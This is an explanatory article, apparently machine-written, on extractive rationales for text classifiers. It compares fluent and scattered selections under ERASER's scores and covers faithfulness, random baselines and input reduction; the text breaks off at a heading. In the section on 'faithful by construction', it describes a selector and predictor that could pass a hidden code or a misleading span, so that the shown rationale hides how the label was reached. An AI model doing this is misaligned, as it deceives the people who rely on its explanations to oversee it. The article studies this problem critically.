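# Fluency and faithfulness in selected rationales: why scattered words can score well as explanations

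## What a selected rationale is, and what fluent and faithful mean

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or the charge that fits the facts of a criminal case. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return a label without a reason. One common way to supply a reason is to highlight some of the text's words and offer them as the grounds for the decision. Researchers call the highlighted words a rationale. This kind of rationale is selected, or "extractive", meaning that every word in it comes from the text itself.

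The words that most help a classifier are often not next to each other. In *Learning from the Best*, Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained a system to predict charges, applicable laws and terms of penalty from descriptions of Chinese criminal cases, then asked people to rate how fluent its rationales were. To explain fluency to the raters, they contrasted the sentence "He stole an iPhone in the room" with the words "stole iPhone room". If a classifier labels that sentence as theft, the three words support the label reasonably well, even though they don't form a fluent sentence.

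Those three words are selection A. Selection B is the first four words of the same sentence, "He stole an iPhone". It does not come from the rating instructions, but it resembles the example in *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* (2023), where "he stole the mobile phone" is the rationale for a prediction of theft.

A classifier works on tokens, and a token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. If each of the seven words counts as one token, a list of seven ones and zeros, called the mask, can describe any selection.

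| | He | stole | an | iPhone | in | the | room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selection B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection A is scattered: its tokens have gaps between them. Selection B is contiguous, one unbroken stretch of text.

### The selector and the predictor

Highlighting an ordinary classifier's important words afterwards is risky because, in a modern language model, the internal representation of one word can carry information from every other word in the text. A high importance score on "iPhone" may therefore partly reflect "stole". For this reason, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) call it misleading to present a heat map of such scores over the original words as an explanation, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*.

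Another approach builds the selection into the classifier. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the work between two networks, a generator and an encoder, which later papers mostly call the selector and the predictor. The selector reads the whole text x = (x₁, …, x_l) and gives each token a probability of selection. Sampling from those probabilities produces the mask z = (z₁, …, z_l), where each z_t is 1 or 0. The rationale is the set of tokens with z_t = 1, and the predictor must predict the label from those tokens alone. With selection A, the predictor receives "stole iPhone room" without the other four words.

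Lei and colleagues trained the selector and the predictor on texts and their correct outputs, with no human-marked rationales. The predictor learns from its own errors, while the selector learns only indirectly, from how well the predictor did with the tokens it received. In an example from Sha and colleagues' paper, a defendant has stolen a phone from a dormitory room. The predictor gives theft a probability of 0.99 when it receives the words that a person marked as the rationale, but only 0.64 when the selector misses the words "he stole a VIVO X9". The lower probability shows that the selection as a whole was poor, but not which words were missing.

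Lei and colleagues required a rationale to consist of short, coherent pieces of text and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full input. In formalizing the problem, they first assumed that a short selection is interpretable. On that assumption alone, A would be better than B because it has three tokens rather than four. But they also added a term to the training objective that favours phrases over isolated words. The preference for connected text therefore entered the field as a separate requirement, which neither brevity nor predictive success ensures by itself.

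The two networks do not have to learn together. Jain and colleagues' system, FRESH, uses three models in sequence:

1. A first classifier learns the task from full texts. Its only job afterwards is to supply an importance score for every token.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection, either directly by a rule or as a separate network trained to imitate the rule's output.
3. A final classifier trains on the selected snippets and never receives anything else.

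Jain and colleagues tried two rules for the extractor. One selects the k highest-scoring tokens wherever they fall, which gives scattered words, as in rationale A. The other selects the run of k adjacent tokens with the highest total score, which gives connected words, as in rationale B. Only this rule has to change to switch between the two kinds of rationale.

### Four properties that can come apart

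Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and researchers often measure it by agreement with the reasons people would give. An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that learns from human-written explanations and then writes out reasons for a classifier's decisions. It will produce reasons like those people give, but they may not reflect how the classifier worked.

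A rationale is fluent to the extent that its tokens read as grammatical, connected text, and readable to the extent that people find it easy to read and understand. Readability therefore depends more on the reader than grammar does. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) write that what they call comprehensibility has no common standard, and that a doctor will follow an explanation full of medical terms that loses a layperson. Terms vary across the field, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that other authors use "human-interpretability" for readability and "persuasiveness" for plausibility.

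A selection can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose nearly every mention of an iPhone in a classifier's training texts came from a theft case, and the classifier now predicts theft whenever the word appears. Most people would accept selection B as the explanation for its prediction. B is fluent and plausible, but it is a poor account of this classifier because three of its four words played no part in the decision. The single word "iPhone" would be faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing. The phrase "in the room" is fluent but gives no evidence of theft. Selection A is plausible, though not fluent. Fluent text can also be hard to read. A long sentence from a statute may be perfectly grammatical and still take more effort than "stole iPhone room".

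The mismatch matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Fluency could make this worse, because a well-formed phrase is easier to believe than scattered words.

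An explanation can help people do better work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, and their results would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of quality nor human-provided correct answers. This strict rule follows from their definition, because people who already knew how the model had reached its decision would not need the explanation.

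### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Selector-predictor systems seem to avoid these problems. Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected snippet, so no other token in the document can contribute to its output. This holds however complicated the predictor is. It also holds if the importance scores in the first step are a poor explanation of the first classifier, because they only determine which tokens go forward. Jain and colleagues limit their claim of faithfulness to the final predictor.

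In the theft example, someone who sees the rationale "stole iPhone room" knows for certain that the predictor did not use "He". That would be useful to know if the classifier were supposed to ignore a defendant's sex, although it only covers the predictor, which is half of the system.

The guarantee is that the predictor used no tokens outside the rationale. It does not show how the predictor used the tokens inside, or whether it used any particular one. Given selection A, the predictor may have relied on "stole" and "iPhone" together, or on "iPhone" alone. Given selection B, it may have ignored "He" and "an". This is a particular problem for contiguous selections, which may include some tokens only because they sit between two useful ones.

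The guarantee also doesn't explain why the selector chose these tokens. The selector reads the whole text and is itself an unexplained neural network. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how the selector may in effect decide the label from one span and then pass on a different span that reliably leads the predictor to the same label. In the paper's example, a product review mixes praise and complaints. The selector decides that the review is positive and passes on only the word "nice". The predictor then outputs "positive", and an onlooker concludes that the review counted as positive because of that word. The onlooker cannot see that the selector had already weighed the praise against the complaints.

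In an extreme case, a selector and predictor trained together could develop a code. The selector might send "He" whenever the full text describes a theft and "room" whenever it does not. The predictor would be accurate and would receive only the rationale, but a reader could not learn anything about the theft from the word "He". Separate training, as in FRESH, prevents the two from developing such a code jointly, but the underlying problem remains because the scores still come from a model that has read the whole text and produced its own answer.

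Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting any method as inherently interpretable just because of its design, and say this claim needs checking like any other. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than pass or fail a method. Faithfulness by construction is therefore best read as a useful guarantee about one step of the process.

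The guarantee also doesn't help us choose between A and B, because either one meets it if that one was the predictor's only input. The full seven-word sentence would meet it too, and would be fluent, but highlighting every word explains nothing. A rationale has to be short to be useful, and the conflict between fluency and evidence arises from that limit on length.

### Why grammar and evidence compete

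Most of the evidence for a label such as theft is in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words such as "he", "an", "in" and "the" carry most of the grammar, but they appear in texts of every kind and so do little to distinguish one label from another. When a rationale can include only a few tokens, each function word takes the place of a word that could provide evidence.

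Suppose a scoring method gives 0.40 to "stole", 0.30 to "iPhone", 0.18 to "room", 0.05 to "He", 0.03 to "in", and 0.02 each to "an" and "the". Selection A is the three highest-scoring tokens, which total 0.88. Selection B is the best unbroken run of four tokens, which totals 0.77. A has a higher total with fewer tokens. Two of B's four tokens, "He" and "an", add only 0.07 between them, and B leaves out "room" because a run that reached it would also have to include "in" and "the".

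The result does not depend much on the invented numbers. Any run of k adjacent tokens is also one of the possible sets of k tokens, so requiring the tokens to be adjacent can lower the highest possible total but cannot raise it.

This argument adds up scores token by token, which assumes that each word contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind heat-map explanations, without endorsing it. The assumption often fails in real language. In "He did not steal an iPhone", the function word "not" reverses the label, and it matters only because it negates "steal". Content words therefore usually matter more to the label than function words do, but there are exceptions, including some of the cases where a reader most needs the function words.

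Not all neighbouring words need to be kept together. Sha and colleagues point out that it makes more sense to keep "He stole" or "the victim" together than a full stop followed by "He", or a closing bracket followed by "in". A method that tries equally hard to keep every pair of neighbours together will often select useless tokens just because they are next to useful ones. Researchers have still kept looking for connected rationales because, according to Luo and colleagues, they want explanations that are easier to read.

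The usual scores don't measure grammar. Some measure how the label's probability changes when the classifier receives only the rationale, or everything except the rationale. Others measure how much the selected tokens overlap with those that people marked. It is fairly easy to see how "stole iPhone room" could do well on these scores, but harder to interpret that result. We still need to explain exactly why A can score as well as B and, when it does, whether the fault is in A or in the scores.

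## How the ERASER benchmark scores a scattered selection

Papers on selected rationales commonly use the scores defined in *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019). Earlier groups had each used their own data and measures, which made their results hard to compare, so DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven existing datasets and proposed a common set of formulas. They offered the formulas as a starting point and did not claim they were the best possible. The theft sentence is short enough to score by hand with these formulas.

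### Seven datasets with human-marked evidence

Each item in ERASER consists of a text, its correct label, and the parts of the text that a person marked as support for that label.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
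| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | which answer to a common-sense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

In most of ERASER's datasets, annotators marked whole sentences as rationales. In Movie Reviews they marked shorter spans, and in e-SNLI they highlighted individual words. For a contradiction in e-SNLI, they had to highlight at least one word in each of the two sentences, so the rationale had to contain a gap. Some of ERASER's human rationales are therefore fluent simply because annotators marked whole sentences, while others can be as scattered as selection A.

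The human annotations can also be incomplete. Someone who marks two negative sentences in a film review has given enough evidence that the review is negative, but may leave five others unmarked. A model that selects one of those five loses points for a good choice. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for at least part of the test data in Evidence Inference, BoolQ and Movie Reviews. Annotators don't fully agree with each other either. When individual annotators were compared with a reference annotation, their average F1 score (explained below) ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.87 on FEVER, so a model shouldn't be expected to reach 1.

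### Comparing a selection with a person's marks

Suppose an annotator marked "stole an iPhone" in "He stole an iPhone in the room". The simplest comparison counts tokens. Precision is the share of selected tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the selection includes. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

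Selection A, "stole iPhone room", contains two of the three marked tokens and one unmarked token, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3 (0.67). Selection B, "He stole an iPhone", contains all three marked tokens and one unmarked token, so its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.86.

B scores higher because this annotator happened to mark "an", not because of B's grammar. If the annotator had marked only "stole" and "iPhone", A would have scored 0.80 and B 0.67.

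The second comparison looks at spans. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to give credit for near misses, since one extra token spoils an exact match without usually changing the meaning. They borrowed a measure from computer vision, intersection over union (IOU), which divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the number of tokens that either span covers. Matched span by span, the calculation runs as follows:

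1. Split the selection into its unbroken spans.
2. Compute the IOU of each span with each span that the annotator marked.
3. Count a selected span as correct if its IOU with any marked span is more than 0.5.
4. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the matches.

Selection A splits into three one-word spans. "Stole" and "iPhone" each have an IOU of 1/3 with "stole an iPhone", and "room" has an IOU of 0. None of them counts as correct, so A's IOU F1 is 0. Selection B is a single span that shares three tokens with the marked span, and together the two spans cover four. Its IOU is therefore 0.75, which counts as correct, so B's IOU F1 is 1.

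A and B differ in length and content as well as in gaps, so "stole iPhone" and "stole an" make a cleaner comparison. Both contain only two marked tokens, so both have a token F1 of 0.80. The IOU F1 is 0 for "stole iPhone", because each word is a separate span, and 1 for "stole an", which has an IOU of 2/3. Span matching therefore penalizes the gap. But most people would say that "stole iPhone" explains the label better, and "stole an" isn't a grammatical phrase. The score rewards adjacent tokens, and adjacency is only a rough measure of fluency.

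A low IOU F1 doesn't always mean a selection has gaps, either. "He stole an" is unbroken, but its IOU of exactly 0.5 is not above the threshold, so it scores 0. The result also depends on where the annotator left gaps. If the annotator had marked "stole" and "iPhone" as two separate words, two of A's three spans would match exactly and its IOU F1 would be 0.80. B's one long span would have an IOU of only 1/4 with each marked word and would score 0. Span matching tests whether a selection breaks up the text in roughly the same way as the annotator did, so it favours connected text only when the annotator's marks are connected.

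For methods that score every token, ERASER also uses AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation lowers a cut-off from the highest score to the lowest and records precision and recall at each step. With the invented importance scores from the previous section, "stole" and "iPhone" come first, and precision is 1 at both. The third marked word, "an", is tied for the lowest score, so it enters only when the whole sentence is selected and precision is 3/7. The average of the three precisions, a common approximation to the area, is 0.81. Placing "an" last lowers the score, again only because the annotator marked it.

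### Comparing the classifier's confidence

Agreement with a person can't show that the classifier used the selected words. To test that, DeYoung and colleagues used the classifier's own probabilities. Let m(x) be the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class given the full text x. Let r be the rationale and x \ r the text without it.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

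Sufficiency is the fall in probability when the classifier is given only the rationale, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when it is given everything except the rationale, so a high value is good. Either can be negative if the classifier is more confident on the reduced text than on the full text.

The probabilities in this table are invented, based on the assumption that "room" carries a little evidence of theft and the function words carry almost none.

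| What the classifier reads | Probability of theft (invented) |
|---|---|
| He stole an iPhone in the room | 0.95 |
| stole iPhone room (only A) | 0.94 |
| He stole an iPhone (only B) | 0.92 |
| stole an iPhone (only the human rationale) | 0.92 |
| He an in the (A removed) | 0.30 |
| in the room (B removed) | 0.35 |
| He in the room (human rationale removed) | 0.36 |

Subtracting each from 0.95 gives the last two columns below.

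| Selection | Token F1 | IOU F1, by span | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stole iPhone room | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| B: He stole an iPhone | 0.86 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Human: stole an iPhone | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

A does best on both classifier-based scores, ahead of B and even the human rationale. The formulas allow this result, though other invented numbers could reverse it, for instance if the classifier lost confidence on ungrammatical text. Experiments would have to show whether real classifiers stay this confident on fragments.

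Neither formula accounts for length. A rationale containing the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, and removing it would leave the classifier with an empty input. Comparisons are therefore fair only between selections of similar size. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues suggest selecting the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset.

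They also propose a version that avoids choosing a single k. It groups the tokens into five bins, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% by importance score, and averages the results:

aggregate comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [m(x) − m(x \ r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of bins, 5, and r_k contains all tokens up to and including bin k. In a text of 100 tokens, again with invented probabilities, the classifier might give theft 0.95 on the full text, and then 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 after the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens are removed. The falls from 0.95 are 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80, and the k = 0 term, with no tokens removed, is 0. These six terms add up to 2.20, and their average is 0.37. Aggregate sufficiency is calculated in the same way, except that the classifier receives only the top tokens.

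This version scores an ordering of the tokens rather than one selection, and it fills the bins by rank, regardless of where the tokens appear in the text. In the theft sentence, half of the seven tokens, rounded down, is three, and the three highest-ranked tokens are selection A. A contiguous selection such as B would never come up, because the method would have to rank "He" and "an" above "room".

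Of all these scores, only IOU F1 matched span by span has a term that depends on whether the selected tokens are adjacent. Shuffling the words of a sentence, along with their marks and scores, would not change token F1 or AUPRC. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed by passing the tokens to the classifier in order, so a gap can affect them, but only to the extent that the classifier reacts to it.

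### When IOU adds nothing to token F1

Many papers report an IOU score next to token F1. Whether that score reflects gaps between the selected words depends on how it is computed. If a paper computes the overlap over the whole selection at once instead of span by span, its IOU score is only token F1 on a different scale.

Let I be the number of tokens that the selection and the human rationale share, and let S and H be their sizes. Then precision is I/S, recall is I/H, and

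F = 2I / (S + H)

The union contains S + H − I tokens, since adding the sizes counts the shared tokens twice. Now

2 − F = 2(S + H − I) / (S + H)

and dividing the first expression by the second gives

F / (2 − F) = I / (S + H − I) = IOU

Selection A has an IOU of 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.5, which is two shared tokens out of the four that either covers. B has an IOU of 0.86 / 1.14 = 0.75. The formula doesn't account for gaps, and a higher F always means a higher IOU, so the two scores always rank selections in the same order.

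The published scores for beer reviews in *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* follow this pattern. The paper introduced InfoCal, a selector-predictor system trained partly with a reward for fluent selections. It defines IOU F1 with the 0.5 threshold, as ERASER does. For the appearance of the beers, it reports that InfoCal has a token F1 of 84.0 and an IOU F1 of 72.4, which matches 84.0 / (200 − 84.0) = 72.4%. The same calculation reproduces the IOU F1 of all six methods on all three aspects of the beers, 18 pairs of numbers, to within 0.1. The paper describes a different calculation, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the IOU F1 scores probably follow from the token F1 scores. The IOU column for beer reviews therefore gives no information about gaps that the token F1 column doesn't.

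### The same token F1 with different spans

In ERASER's own results on Movie Reviews, the system with the highest token F1 (0.322) also had the lowest IOU F1 (0.012) of the four tested that make a definite selection. This was the selector-predictor system of Lei and colleagues, trained without human rationales. When DeYoung and colleagues also trained its selector on human rationales, token F1 fell to 0.285 and IOU F1 rose to 0.124.

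Scattered words would produce a result like the first one, and so would a selection that is far too long. A random ordering of the tokens had an AUPRC of 0.259 on the same dataset, and for a random ordering that figure is close to the share of tokens that people marked. By that estimate, selecting every word of every review would give a token F1 of about 0.41 and an IOU F1 near 0. All four systems had a lower token F1 than selecting everything probably would have. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the selections were scattered or too long.

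A more informative case comes from hate speech. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Annotators classed each post as hateful, offensive or normal and, for the first two classes, highlighted the words or phrases that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, in a dataset where the average post has 23.4. *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* reports ERASER's scores on this dataset for several systems, including these three:

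| System | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, five tokens with the highest attention | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Bernoulli (Lei and colleagues' selector-predictor) | 0.482 | 0.138 | 0.324 | 0.003 |
| InfoCal | 0.493 | 0.206 | 0.436 | −0.097 |

BERT is a language model that Google trained on large amounts of text and others later adapted to tasks like this one. Attention weights are numbers inside such a model that determine how much each token contributes to the representation of another, and researchers often use them as importance scores. Picking the five highest-scoring tokens gives a scattered selection.

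BERT's five tokens score slightly higher than InfoCal's selections on token F1 and comprehensiveness, but InfoCal's IOU F1 is more than 1.5 times BERT's. These IOU figures can't be overlaps computed over the whole selection, as the beer review figures are, because a token F1 of 0.497 would then correspond to an IOU of about 0.33. IOU F1 therefore seems to capture something that token F1 doesn't, and InfoCal's higher score is consistent with its selected tokens being next to each other more often.

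However, the comparison has several weaknesses. InfoCal uses a smaller recurrent network without BERT's pretraining, and it labels 63.0% of posts correctly, compared with 69.0% for BERT. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences between one classifier's own probabilities, so BERT's 0.447 and InfoCal's 0.436 are not on the same scale. BERT was also trained on complete posts, while InfoCal's predictor was trained on selections, so fragments are normal input for it. Finally, the rule for BERT always selects five tokens, while the number InfoCal selects can vary.

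The Bernoulli row helps with the first weakness, because that system uses the same type of network as InfoCal. The two differ by only 0.011 in token F1 but by 0.068 in IOU F1, so the difference between BERT and a smaller network doesn't fully explain the higher IOU F1. But InfoCal also differs from Bernoulli in ways unrelated to fluency, including a second model that guides the selector, and the table can't separate their effects.

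Across all 14 rows of that table, a system that scores well on one measure can score poorly on another. The system with the highest IOU F1 (0.222) has the second-lowest comprehensiveness (0.281), while the one with the highest comprehensiveness (0.500) has the lowest IOU F1 (0.112). The first is a recurrent network and the second is BERT, both trained on human rationales, so the difference between classifiers may also account for much of this.

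### Newer evaluations still have no score for fluency

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of training hate speech classifiers on human rationales and sorts existing scores into three groups. The plausibility group contains token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC. The faithfulness group contains sufficiency and comprehensiveness, along with "soft" versions that disturb each token in proportion to its importance score instead of keeping or deleting it. The complexity group measures how concentrated the importance is on a few tokens.

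The two complexity measures are entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the importance, and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Neither depends on the tokens' positions, so complexity doesn't reflect readability. In the theft sentence, suppose "room" and "an" swapped their invented scores of 0.18 and 0.02. The top three tokens would change from "stole iPhone room" to "stole an iPhone", a connected phrase, but both complexity measures would stay the same.

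The results of Muscato and colleagues also show why IOU F1 scores should be compared carefully across papers. Two versions of one training method have similar token F1 on HateXplain, 0.504 and 0.552, but IOU F1 of 0.141 and 0.498. The gap in IOU F1 could reflect much better placed spans in the second version or a different way of counting matches, and these scores aren't enough to tell which.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) evaluates explanations for plausibility and faithfulness, again by selecting either the top K tokens or all tokens above a threshold. Among four explanation methods, attention has the highest IOU with human rationales on both of its datasets. The scores are lower on the dataset with shorter, noisier posts that mix languages, and the paper suggests that such posts make exact token overlap harder. Like ERASER's bins, its selection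 rules depend only on a token's rank or score.

### Human rationales that fail the tests

If a human rationale is the right answer, it should score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER, with four kinds of classifier, and found that human rationales often scored badly. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, was generally the most accurate classifier, yet in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests. The comprehensiveness of human rationales for RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.5.

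Carton and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI in which the annotator's selection is scattered. The first sentence describes a man who "sits" on a couch, and the second has him "laying" down on it. The annotator marked only those two words, a sensible way to show the contradiction. When the classifier read only the two words, its confidence in its answer collapsed. Sufficiency was almost as bad as it can be, while comprehensiveness was 0.999. Carton and colleagues blame the classifier, which had not learned the rule that a person would apply. Another possible reason is that "sits" and "laying" contradict each other only if they describe the same man at the same time, and the words that establish this were missing. So scattered words don't always score well, and they may score worst when the label depends on how the words relate to each other.

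Carton and colleagues also tested whether the fragmented form of the input was part of the problem. They trained some classifiers on full texts and others on human rationales alone, then tested both on rationales. Training on rationales improved accuracy in four of the six datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI. A poor sufficiency score may therefore partly reflect a classifier's lack of training on fragments. In the comparison of A and B, a classifier trained only on full sentences may lower A's score because of its form, even if A contains all the evidence.

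Another difficulty is that some classifiers favour one label before they have read anything. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, the classifier answered "no attack" even on an empty input. An empty rationale for a harmless comment therefore seemed almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference N, the fall in probability between the full text and an empty input. In ERASER's terms, their corrected scores are

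normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher values better for both. If the invented classifier gives theft 0.25 on an empty input, N is 0.70. Selection A then has 0.99 and 0.93, and B has 0.96 and 0.86. The correction makes it easier to compare classifiers or labels. It can't put B ahead of A, because it divides both by the same N.

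Their last proposal is to delete tokens from a rationale at random and plot how quickly the two scores fall. If a rationale contains many irrelevant tokens, both should fall slowly, since most deletions remove nothing of value. If the tokens depend on each other, sufficiency should fall quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. This method can distinguish padding from evidence, which the basic scores can't, but it would probably count "He" and "an" in B as padding, although they make B readable.

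### Random words as a baseline

A comprehensiveness of 0.65 is hard to interpret alone, because removing three random words might have produced 0.60. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. It scores each using the ratio behind Carton and colleagues' normalized sufficiency, without the limits. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the rationale beats, and 50% is no better than chance.

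In their worked example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty input 0.50. The rationale "gorgeous seductive" alone gets 0.72, so it preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. It beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. They then repeat the test, replacing the unselected words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. The input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61, and the win rate to 68%. The choice between deleting and replacing may matter especially for scattered selections, because the replacements land between the selected words, whereas they would leave a contiguous phrase intact.

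Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets, using either attention or gradients to find the important tokens. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's representation. In the deletion test, the selected tokens did worse than random ones, with a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. By a count of their results, 14 of those 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In one case, the method selected "a" but not the adjectives that expressed the opinion.

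Basu and Chakraborty also compared the verdicts from their random-selection test with ERASER's scores in 120 configurations, which combined ten models, six reasoning tasks and two measures (sufficiency and comprehensiveness). The verdicts and scores disagreed in 53 configurations, or 44%. In 49 of those, ERASER's score was favourable and the comparison with random selections was not. Basu and Chakraborty describe the 44% as disagreement on comprehensiveness, although the 120 configurations and the sample results cover both measures. Their explanation is that removing material almost always harms a model's output, so a large fall in confidence doesn't show that the removed material was especially important.

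This result applies only partly to selected words. The units in the 120 configurations were steps in a model's written reasoning, typically whole sentences, rather than individual words. The 44% also depends on a pass mark of 0.5, which Basu and Chakraborty chose for the comparison because ERASER doesn't set one. The general objection to raw scores still applies to words, and the 18 of 56 combinations are better evidence for it than the 44%.

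The objection is slightly unfair to DeYoung and colleagues, who did publish scores for random orderings, though without a statistical test. On e-SNLI, the words that attention ranked highest had a worse aggregate sufficiency score (0.583) than words picked at random (0.487), since lower is better.

Random sets of single tokens are a reasonable baseline for selection A but a less suitable one for B. Only four of the 35 ways to choose four tokens from seven are unbroken, so nearly all the sets compared with B would be scattered. B could then score better because it contains better evidence or because it gives the classifier a more normal phrase to read. Testing whether B is the right phrase would require comparing it with random phrases of the same length.

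## Input reduction: classifiers that keep their answer on one or two words

Sufficiency depends on how a classifier responds to a fragment, and some classifiers stay confident on fragments that are meaningless to people. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same.

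Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer y on the input x, and let x₋ᵢ be the input without word i. The importance of word i is the fall in probability when that word goes:

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, stop and keep the last version that gave the original answer.

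Computing g exactly requires running the model once per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated it from gradients. They say the estimate picked the same words for deletion. To find the shortest fragments, they also added a search that considers up to five of the least important words at each step.

### Fragments that people can't use

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks. In SQuAD, the model picks out the answer to a question from a paragraph. In SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, it compares two sentences. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence, and left the rest of the input intact.

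One SQuAD paragraph explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cuts the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gives the correct answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. By ERASER's formula, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

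This example is typical. The average SQuAD question fell from 11.5 words to 2.3, the average SNLI sentence from 7.5 to 1.5, and the average VQA question from 6.2 to 2.3. Confidence dropped slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also asked workers to choose between each reduced version and a version of the same length made by deleting words at random.

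| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred reduced to random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The comparison with the model is a little unfair to people. The procedure stops before the model's answer changes, so the model can't lose accuracy, but the workers can. The last column avoids this problem and is more damaging, because workers had little or no preference for the reduced inputs over random ones, except on VQA. The drop for "neither" is probably small because that is a natural answer when a fragment gives too little information.

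"Did" is also a much worse fragment than selection A. Most people could guess theft from "stole iPhone room", but nobody could work out the question from "did". So lack of grammar is only part of the problem with reduced inputs. Most of them also lack the information a person would need.

The model can also rely on the paragraph, which is left intact. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the procedure in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* and found that 40% of SQuAD questions could lose every word without changing the answer. In those cases the model was answering from the paragraph alone, so a leftover "did" may also contribute very little. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model reads only one text.

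### Why one or two words can be enough

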